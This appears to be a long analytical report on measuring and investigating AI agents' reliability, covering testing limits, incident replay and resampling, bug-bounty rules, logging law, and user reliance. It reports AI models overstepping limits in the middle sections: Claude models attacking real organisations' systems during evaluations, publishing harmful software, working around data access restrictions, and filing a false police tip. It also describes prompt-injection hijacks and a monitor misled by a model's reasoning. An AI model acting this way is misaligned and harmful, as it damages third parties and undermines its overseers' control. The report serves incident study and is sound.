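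Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Copies of one model also share weights and training, so their errors are likely to overlap even more.

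Shared failures do not change the expected number of failures, though. They make things worse only when simultaneous failures do more damage than scattered ones, or when they defeat a safeguard such as voting or insurance. Run-to-run variation helps in these cases because it spreads the failures out.

### A consistent agent that fails every user at once

Suppose the developer removes all variation from the bookkeeping agent, so that the same request always leads to the same trajectory. The agent handles every invoice correctly except those dated 29 February, for which it deletes the customer list. In late 2027 the developer tests it on 10,000 real requests from that year, ten times each. All 100,000 runs succeed, and outcome consistency is perfect. On 29 February 2028, 50,000 firms each enter an invoice, and all of them lose their customer lists.

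Suppose a different agent deletes the list at random in one run out of 1,461, the number of days in four years. If the same firms each enter one invoice a day, it would delete as many lists over four years as the consistent agent does in one day. But the developer's test would almost certainly have caught the fault. Even if it hadn't, about 34 firms would have lost their lists on the first day, and the developer could have withdrawn the agent then.

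Determinism does help once somebody has found the fault, because the developer can reproduce it and check the repair. It also makes the worst-case claim depend only on the inputs, since each input either causes a deletion or doesn't. But nobody can check every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different requests of 20 tokens.

### The case against a literal worst-case standard

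At any temperature above zero, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance. If a deletion command is 12 tokens long and each token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent will write the command with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁸. The claim that the agent never writes it is strictly false, but nobody will ever see it happen. A standard that counted every possible output would reject safe and dangerous agents alike. Some software makes certain outputs impossible by discarding unlikely tokens before it samples, but it discards harmless tokens too.

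This objection is weaker when attackers are involved. An output with a negligible probability after one request may be quite likely after another, so the developer has to show that the probability stays negligible for every request an attacker could send.

That is hard to show even for one kind of harm. A developer can train another model to search for harmful inputs, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that none exist. A proof requires an exact definition of the harm, which is possible for "deletes a record" but not for "misleads the customer". Inspecting the model's internal computation may reveal a problem without ruling out others. Navaie, who argues for much stricter standards of evidence, accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system.

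Assuming the worst everywhere would also waste developers' limited resources. Shlegeris notes that people use worst-case thinking for several different reasons and often confuse them. Cryptographers, for example, assume that someone intercepts every message. They don't believe this is true, but a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier situations. This is a good way to choose a research problem, but a firm that treated every failure of its agent this way would spend as much on preventing misdated invoices as on protecting its customer list.

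Limits outside the model can avoid much of this problem. If the bank refuses to let agent B pay out more than $50,000 in a run, the largest loss falls from $10 million to $50,000, and the average loss falls from $10 a run to five cents. The limit also makes the average much easier to test. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the average loss is $150 instead of $30,000, and bringing it down to $10 takes 15,000 clean runs instead of three million. The developer then makes a worst-case claim about the small piece of ordinary software that enforces the limit, and only an average-case claim about the model.

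The worst-case claim about the limit can still be wrong. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a formal description of a product, which may not match the real product. An accounting system might block the agent's "delete" command but allow it to merge two customers, which also destroys one of the records. A limit on each run will not stop an agent from losing $50,000 in each of 200 runs, so the firm needs a daily limit too.

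*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes a standard from Christiano that combines the two approaches by requiring the model to always behave acceptably and to earn a high reward on average. The firm would judge the bookkeeping agent by its worst case on a short list of unacceptable actions, such as deleting records or paying unknown accounts, and by its average on the quality of its invoices. This seems the most workable standard for agents, especially if the firm can enforce most of the list outside the model.

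### Failure rates in safety engineering

People who want strict standards for AI often point to aviation, where a catastrophic failure must have a probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. This is a tail claim, and the permitted probability depends on how severe the failure is. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* lists the limits under European rules for one category of vertical take-off aircraft as 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure and 10⁻³ for a minor one.

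IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The software company itemis lists the permitted failure rates:

| Level | Failures per use, for a function that rarely has to act | Failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
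| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as less than 10⁻⁵, which is stricter than this table's range for a function that rarely acts.

Even the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves some chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that this rate gives a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years, or about 100 million flying hours. A developer can set a target for an agent in the same way. If users start a billion runs a year and society will accept a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, the rate must be about 10⁻¹⁰ per run.

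But these figures never covered software faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation requirement excluded such faults. The SIL figures likewise cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part. For faults in the software or its specification, the standard sets requirements for the development process. An agent's worst failures are much more like software faults than worn-out parts, so a developer would be wrong to cite 10⁻⁹ as established practice for systems like agents.

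Aviation also has a worst-case rule, which may be more useful for agents. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), manufacturers should assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however improbable, and the failure must not prevent a safe landing. They should also assume further failures on the same flight unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. The current version of the guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still refers to a "no-single-failure requirement".

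An agent's model is a single component in this sense. A designer who followed the rule would assume that the model will at some point issue the most damaging command its tools allow, and would make sure something else stops it. For the bookkeeping agent, that could be a payment limit, a backup or a person who approves deletions. The designer doesn't need to know how likely the command is, but the likelihood of a combination of failures does matter, so a second model with the same blind spots would be a poor safeguard.

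The FAA also makes exceptions where nobody can calculate a probability. Evacuations vary too much for a manufacturer to work out how likely each situation is, so for some evacuation equipment the agency instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. Navaie similarly rejects a numerical target for AI alignment, because developers lack historical failure rates and clearly defined kinds of failure, and the behaviour changes over time. Navaie proposes only that the evidence should get stronger as the possible harm gets more severe and harder to undo.

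### The limits of testing

Someone has to show that the agent achieves whatever rate its developer promises. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long this would take for a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the average time to a failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. With 10,000 copies, it would be 114 years.

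Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a different direction. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, they derive the probability that it will run for a further time t after a failure-free test of length t₀:

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have the same confidence that it will run for a billion hours without failing, an engineer must either test it for a billion hours or have strong evidence from elsewhere.

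Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. The most frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that only another long test would reveal. An agent's developer faces the same difficulty with every new version of the model.

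Agents are easier to test than flight controls in some ways. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, their million years would shrink to about 16 months. A developer can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. At ten minutes and $0.30 a run, the 300,000 failure-free runs that support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 1,000 machines about two days and cost $90,000, which a large company could easily afford. Supporting a rate of 1 in a billion would take the same machines 57 years and cost $900 million.

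In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. But as the number of runs grows, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether it resembles real use and whether the grader recognises every failure. If there is a 2% chance that the grader cannot detect a certain kind of harm at all, even a billion clean runs will not reduce that chance. They also denied setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence the claim requires.

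A developer may also cite its record with earlier models as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of argument too. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer that has released nine models without a disaster, this is 10/11, or about 91%. That is far below the confidence needed when the harm could be catastrophic, and the calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

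### The wording of a real claim

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's main models, would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged it to be "very low, but not completely negligible".

This is a tail claim without a number. It specifies a severity and allows for a probability above zero, so it is more honest than a promise that the model is safe. But one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and nothing short of a catastrophe could show which was right. Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were not arguing that the risk had fallen below a level set in advance. Anthropic's policy does require such an argument for more capable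 models, whose risks must be reduced to "acceptable levels".

Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these general points were enough, so they also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one. Their main argument relies little on counting harmless runs.

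Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish evidence that a system has no faults from evidence that its failure rate is below some limit. Confidence that a model has no dangerous goals resembles confidence that a system has no faults. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a model has no such goals, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% if it does. The overall risk is then 0.05%. If a model with dangerous goals would behave well in tests, more test runs without a failure would hardly change that figure. Better evidence that the model has no such goals, or stronger safeguards in case it does, would lower the risk.

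An internal Anthropic team and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report. Both had access to unpublished evidence, and both endorsed the risk assessment but criticised parts of the argument. Such outside checks appear to be rare in AI alignment research. In a pilot survey of ten papers, Navaie found none whose central claim had been independently verified and only four that reported worst-case or adversarial results. Because the sample is so small, up to about 28% of such papers could still have independent verification.

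## Reproducing and reporting an incident

An agent that causes serious damage in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs can still do so several times in a million runs. Someone then has to find out what happened and how likely it is to happen again. The natural first step is to reproduce the incident, but people use "reproduce" for three different procedures, which need different materials and support different conclusions.

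Suppose a firm's accounts contain two entries for Harlow Design, and the firm asks the bookkeeping agent to merge them. The agent merges one of them with Harmon Dental instead, which destroys Harmon's record, and the firm complains to the developer.

### Replay, rerun and resampling

In a replay, the investigator steps through the recorded trajectory without running the model again. If the record is complete, the replay shows what the agent did and what it had read before each action. For example, it might show that a search for "Har" returned three customers and the agent selected the wrong one. It cannot show whether the agent would make the same mistake if it were run again.

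In a rerun, the investigator restores the accounts to their original state and has the agent attempt the whole task again. Many reruns show how often the harm occurs.

In resampling, the investigator restores the state just before the harmful step, here the list of three customers, and runs the model from there many times. If it ticks Harmon Dental in 30 of 100 continuations, the mistake was a likely one in that situation. The investigator can also edit the list, for instance by adding addresses, to see whether the mistake becomes rarer.

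Resampling does not show how often a run gets to that situation. If only one merge in 50 produces such a list, the agent destroys the wrong record in about 0.6% of merges (0.3 × 0.02), and an investigator who reported 30% would overstate the risk by a factor of 50. But when the harm is rare, resampling takes much less compute than complete reruns, since it would take about 5,000 reruns to see 30 deletions.

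| | What it needs | What it can establish | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The complete trajectory | What the agent did and what it had read | Missing logs; private data that the firm cannot share |
| Rerun | The same model, scaffold, settings and starting state | How often complete runs do the harm | Changed websites; retired models; the risk of doing the harm again |
| Resampling | The exact context before the step, the same model, and real or simulated tools | How likely the step was in that situation, and what makes it more or less likely | An incomplete context; unrealistic simulated tools |

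Most of these obstacles get worse with time. An update to the accounting software may add addresses to the customer list, which would remove the confusion that caused the mistake. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator can test only its successor, which is a different agent. Even with everything restored, the way the model's servers batch requests can change the output, so a customer of a commercial API should expect to find how often the mistake recurs rather than reproduce the run exactly.

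### When the incident does not recur

If the developer reruns the merge 20 times and the agent gets it right every time, the rate of wrong merges could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, by the formula for harmless test runs. With a true rate of 1%, all 20 reruns would be correct 82% of the time. Twenty correct reruns are strong evidence only against a very frequent fault, such as one that occurs in half of all runs, which 20 reruns would miss about once in a million attempts.

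These figures assume that the reruns take place under the conditions that produced the fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that bases its advice on each customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a rate limit occasionally blocks the lookup. Customers would complain of bad advice at seemingly random times, and a developer who tested the agent when traffic was low could rerun it a thousand times without seeing the problem. The log of the failed lookup would show the cause.

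If the firm's log contains the wrong merge, clean reruns can't show that it didn't happen. They only help estimate how often it will happen again. A developer who closes the complaint as "could not reproduce" has confused how often the error happens with whether it happened.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. To qualify, the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

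This excludes a hijack that works 10% of the time, although a user's agent that encounters it 20 times has an 88% chance of being hijacked at least once. An attacker who gets the text in front of 10,000 agents would hijack about 1,000 of them.

Behaviour that occurs in well under half of runs can also cause serious harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute declared a security incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The bounty rule concerns hijacking, so it would not have applied here, but a hijack with the same rate and consequences would not qualify.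 A tester who tried that hijack ten times would have about a one in ten chance of never seeing it succeed.

The rule is also hard to apply near its own threshold, as these probabilities show:

| True rate | At least 5 successes in 10 trials | At least 50 successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

A flaw that works exactly half of the time has a 38% chance of working in fewer than five of ten trials. Running more trials raises the chance of falling below half slightly, but makes it much easier to distinguish a flaw that works 40% of the time from one that works 60% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials, so two researchers could report the same flaw and get different answers.

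OpenAI gives no reason for the threshold, but there is a good case for one. Staff have to check every report, and confirming a flaw that works 1% of the time takes about 60 times as many trials as confirming one that works half the time. They also have to check the repair, and while ten clean trials are convincing evidence that a 50% flaw is gone, it takes about 300 to show the same for a 1% flaw.

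A threshold also filters out chance failures. Suppose an agent makes some harmful mistake in 0.5% of its runs, regardless of what it reads. A researcher who tries 1,000 different attack texts once each will see about five apparent hijacks that the texts didn't cause. Few of these would recur if the researcher ran each of those texts even a handful more times.

These arguments support some threshold, but not one as high as 50% for every kind of harm. It would be better to ask researchers for the number of attempts and successes, and to accept lower rates where the damage is greater. Six hijacks in 60 attempts put the rate between about 4% and 20%, which is enough to establish a real flaw if the agent almost never does the same thing without the attack text. OpenAI already relies on severity elsewhere in the programme. A report of a harmful action by its agents that the list doesn't name has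 to show "plausible and material harm", with no minimum rate.

### Resampling real incidents

The most detailed public use of resampling concerns accidents during Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have been able to reach the internet. The models were asked to break into a fictional company's systems and told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave some of them access, and in three incidents they broke into real organisations' systems.

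The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six were runs of the same exercise, and the model attacked the same company in all four, so the average is a poor guide to the rate for any particular exercise.

Rerunning these tasks unchanged would have risked attacking the same organisations again. For a longer study in September, Anthropic therefore cut the recorded trajectories at chosen points, sometimes edited what came before the cut, and had the model continue from there. When a continuation needed more than one step, another Claude model simulated the tool results.

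One incident had seemed to end well. An internal research model broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company, and stopped of its own accord. In July, Anthropic noted that this was the newest of the three models and that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it warned that this needed more testing. The September study resampled the model from the point where it recognised the company, allowing up to ten further actions:

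| Change to the record | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details made to look fictional | 0% |
| Neutral sentence placed in the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Sentence asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Sentence asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

So the good ending may have been luck, although the model may still have usually stopped later. If every further ten actions had another 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the same reasoning instead led it to continue at each opportunity to stop, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The neutral sentence is another reason for caution, because it suggests that inserting any text may change the result somewhat.

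Resampling also undermined the first explanation of a second incident. Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this to be the model's belief. If that belief had been the cause, evidence against it should have changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to the plan, the share of continuations in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, just as often as before.

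Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those continuations the model still looked for a simulated way to carry it out. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote. A replay alone could not have exposed this error, because the replayed record included the model's stated reasons.

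In the incident with four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When resampled without changes, it acted against the company's website in about 69% of continuations. Adding more evidence that the company was real left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of those continuations only read information. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Although the two incidents look alike from outside, making real systems easier to recognise would not have fixed this one.

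These rates depend on where the investigator cuts the trajectory. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to make it more likely to continue, and a resampled run starts with all of them in its context. The simulated tool results may also be unrealistic, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than any single percentage.

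For the same reason, resampling is a weak test of whether a newer model would have caused the incident. Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time from the point where the research model had stopped 5.5% of the time, but it was continuing a break-in that another model had started. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 task so that each model could start from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

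### Incidents that nobody noticed

An investigation can start only when somebody notices that something went wrong. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April 2026, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic found all three within a day. By the end of July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

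Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives one reason for the delay. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a developer reviews a random tenth of its transcripts, it has a 90% chance of missing an incident confined to a single run, even if it recognises every incident it reads.

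The July review was also incomplete because it missed a set of transcripts with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that remained. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

That result depends on how accurately the transcripts are read. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which examine a model's reasoning after the fact, caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was involved. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that searches for rare, serious events, such as a deleted database, prioritize avoiding misses, because a person can quickly check the few cases flagged. But a person cannot check 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

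Further cases emerged in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended action on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had worked around data access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

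Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission.

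Rerunning the agent would have been almost useless here, because a new run would pick other pages, but records settled the matter. Once the police knew what to look for, they found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. If either side had deleted its records by then, only one account of what the agent sent would have remained.

### What to record

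Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive details such as the agent's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues use the possible causes of an incident to identify what information an investigator would need. They group these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the agent's training, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors include an unclear task or a faulty tool. Cognitive errors occur when the agent misreads, misunderstands or decides badly. In the Harmon Dental case, the agent's choice from the list was a cognitive error, and the lack of addresses in the list was a contextual factor that made the error more likely.

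"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools, and make these available to investigators on request. Logs alone are often not enough. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Nobody could have worked that out from the conversations without knowing what had changed in training.

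In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. They add the agent's memory, including every read and write. This matters for accidents too. If the bookkeeping agent keeps notes between tasks, it may have written weeks earlier that Harmon Dental was an old name for Harlow Design, and a rerun with an empty memory would then not repeat the mistake.

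Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish two purposes of a report, reproduction and forensics. Reproduction requires enough detail to rerun the agent. Forensics requires evidence that others can verify, so that it will stand up in an audit or in court. A log may be ideal for resampling but fail to convince a judge because the developer could have edited it. A sealed video of the screen may prove that the agent deleted the record, yet lack the context needed to resample it. They argue that developers have to prepare for forensic use in advance, as part of building and running the agent.

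A developer who tries to keep everything can still miss some of the context. Kirgis and colleagues point out that parts of it come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. In long runs, many scaffolds also replace older text with a summary to save space. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 incident, and after the second time, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged a possible effect on the real world rose from almost zero to about 40%. An investigator who replaced the summary with the full history would resample from a state the model was never in.

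Putting these proposals together with the needs of resampling gives a practical list:

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step, including any summaries | Resampling from that step |
| Every tool call with its arguments and response | Replaying the run; making simulated tools realistic |
| Versions of the model, scaffold, standing instructions and tools, with all settings | Rerunning the same agent |
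| Reads and writes to memory | Finding causes that predate the run |
| Messages between agents, and which agent delegated what | Tracing where a bad instruction came from |
| The agent's permissions | Judging what else it could have done |
| The state of the accounts before and after | Measuring the damage; restoring the starting point |

Such a record is also a risk because it may contain customers' names, passwords and business secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that reports can leak and that attackers may target the reporting system itself. When different machines write parts of the log, differences between their clocks may make it unclear which step came first.

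One solution is to give a few outsiders access under an agreement. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others to protect the organisations concerned. It gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Other researchers can therefore replay one of the incidents but have to rely on Anthropic and METR for the rest.

### Logging and reporting under EU law

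The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events throughout their lifetime, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents. A log could therefore comply with the Act without containing enough detail for resampling.

Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, particularly if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would not have found it.

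The Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems applies from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the requirements for those systems, including the logging rules, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For at least 16 months, a provider might therefore have to report an incident without having had any duty under the Act to keep the log needed to explain it. The effect of the reporting duty during that period is uncertain, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the same postponed chapter as the logging rules.

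Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the code of practice that spells out this duty, nobody can reconstruct all the necessary information afterwards. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model also reports to the AI Office rather than to national authorities.

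A bookkeeping agent probably falls outside the high-risk category. If so, the firm that lost Harmon Dental's record would have no right under these rules to expect a log. It should have asked for one in its contract with the developer, along with a promise to keep the exact model version available for as long as an investigation might need it.

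## Deciding how far to rely on an agent that varies

A firm that uses the bookkeeping agent has to decide how much of the agent's work to check, and the success rate alone is a poor guide. Suppose the firm is choosing between two agents that each succeed at 95% of tasks. The predictable agent fails on all foreign-currency invoices, which make up 5% of the tasks, and no others. The unpredictable agent has a 5% chance of failing at each task.

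At first, either agent gets through 20 tasks in a row without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Once the staff notice that the predictable agent gets foreign invoices wrong, they can enter those by hand, and the agent succeeds at every task they still give it. The unpredictable agent's failures follow no pattern, so its chance of completing 20 in a row stays at 36% and the staff have to check each result.

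If entering an invoice by hand takes ten minutes and checking one takes three, the predictable agent takes up 50 minutes of staff time per 100 tasks. The unpredictable agent takes up 350 minutes, with 300 spent on checking and 50 on redoing the five failures. Doing everything by hand would take 1,000 minutes, so even the unpredictable agent saves time, but only because checking is quick. If checking an invoice took as long as entering it, the firm would save time by not using the unpredictable agent.

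Inconsistency can also be unfair. Rabanser and colleagues note that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. If a shop's agent refunds one customer and turns down another with an identical claim, the second customer has reason to complain, even if the shop's rules allow either decision.

### Whether people learn where an agent fails

The predictable agent is better only if people notice the pattern. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which people played alongside an AI that researchers had sabotaged. One version stopped fighting whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one.

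But people often fail to learn such patterns. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone who has watched the agent enter 50 domestic invoices correctly may well trust it with a foreign one. Updates can also make what people have learned out of date, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) addresses. An update that fixed the errors on foreign invoices but caused occasional failures on credit notes might raise the success rate and still leave the staff worse off, because they would be checking the wrong tasks.

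In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 respectively. Someone who expected the same error rates to continue, and did not mind risk, would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. More errors therefore lowered bids only slightly, and participants undervalued the best tool most. Some of their caution may have been reasonable, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagram themselves.

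It made no significant difference whether the tool failed on simple diagrams or complex ones. But the errors followed a pattern in both cases, so the experiment did not compare learnable errors with random ones, a comparison Anthis and colleagues leave to future work.

### What people say and what they do

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on human factors research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. The firm relies too much on the agent if it accepts a wrong invoice unchecked, and too little if it re-enters a correct one by hand. If the agent is unpredictable, the firm can easily make both mistakes on the same day.

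The largest study of attitudes is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in which an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Unreliability was their most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. In a separate analysis, 37% mentioned that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and most of them had experienced this themselves. Yet 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it.

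These figures do not isolate run-to-run variation, because the category includes both errors that recur every time and errors that appear only occasionally. It covers invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking. The participants were also active users who had already found Claude worth using.

Surveys of people at work show a similar mixture. In a 2025 survey of software developers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trust AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who distrust the tools may use them less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI was bad at mathematics but relied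 on it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

### Experiments with inconsistent answers

To test the effect of inconsistency, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three AI-written passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. They also understood the text somewhat better, although this improvement was clear only among those given two passages.

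People were less likely to give up a correct answer when the passages they read conflicted than when all the passages were wrong. Of the 19 participants who answered correctly and then read only wrong passages, 18 changed to the wrong answer. Of the 16 who answered correctly and then read one correct passage and two wrong ones, 11 changed. The correct passage seems to have helped some people keep their answer, but most still went with the majority. The groups were small, and the whole experiment used a single question.

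Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people agreed less often with a model's inconsistent responses than with its consistent ones. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) found no significant change in trust when people saw ten answers from GPT-4 instead of one, but with only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. In interviews, some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy.

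Users normally see one result at a time and must judge an agent by its record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people consult a chatbot that argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the one that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. Even with feedback, the first experiment found no significant difference between the chatbot that was right half the time and the one that was never right.

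The questions were deliberately difficult, so participants had little other evidence to use. A firm that discovers a wrong invoice date two months later is much like the people without feedback.

None of these experiments had people hand over real work to an agent for weeks and deal with the consequences. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that research on reliance has not directly tested whether people who trust an everyday chatbot check it less. There is therefore little evidence that inconsistency lowers trust in an agent, and even less on whether it makes people check the agent's work more.

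### Checking and retrying

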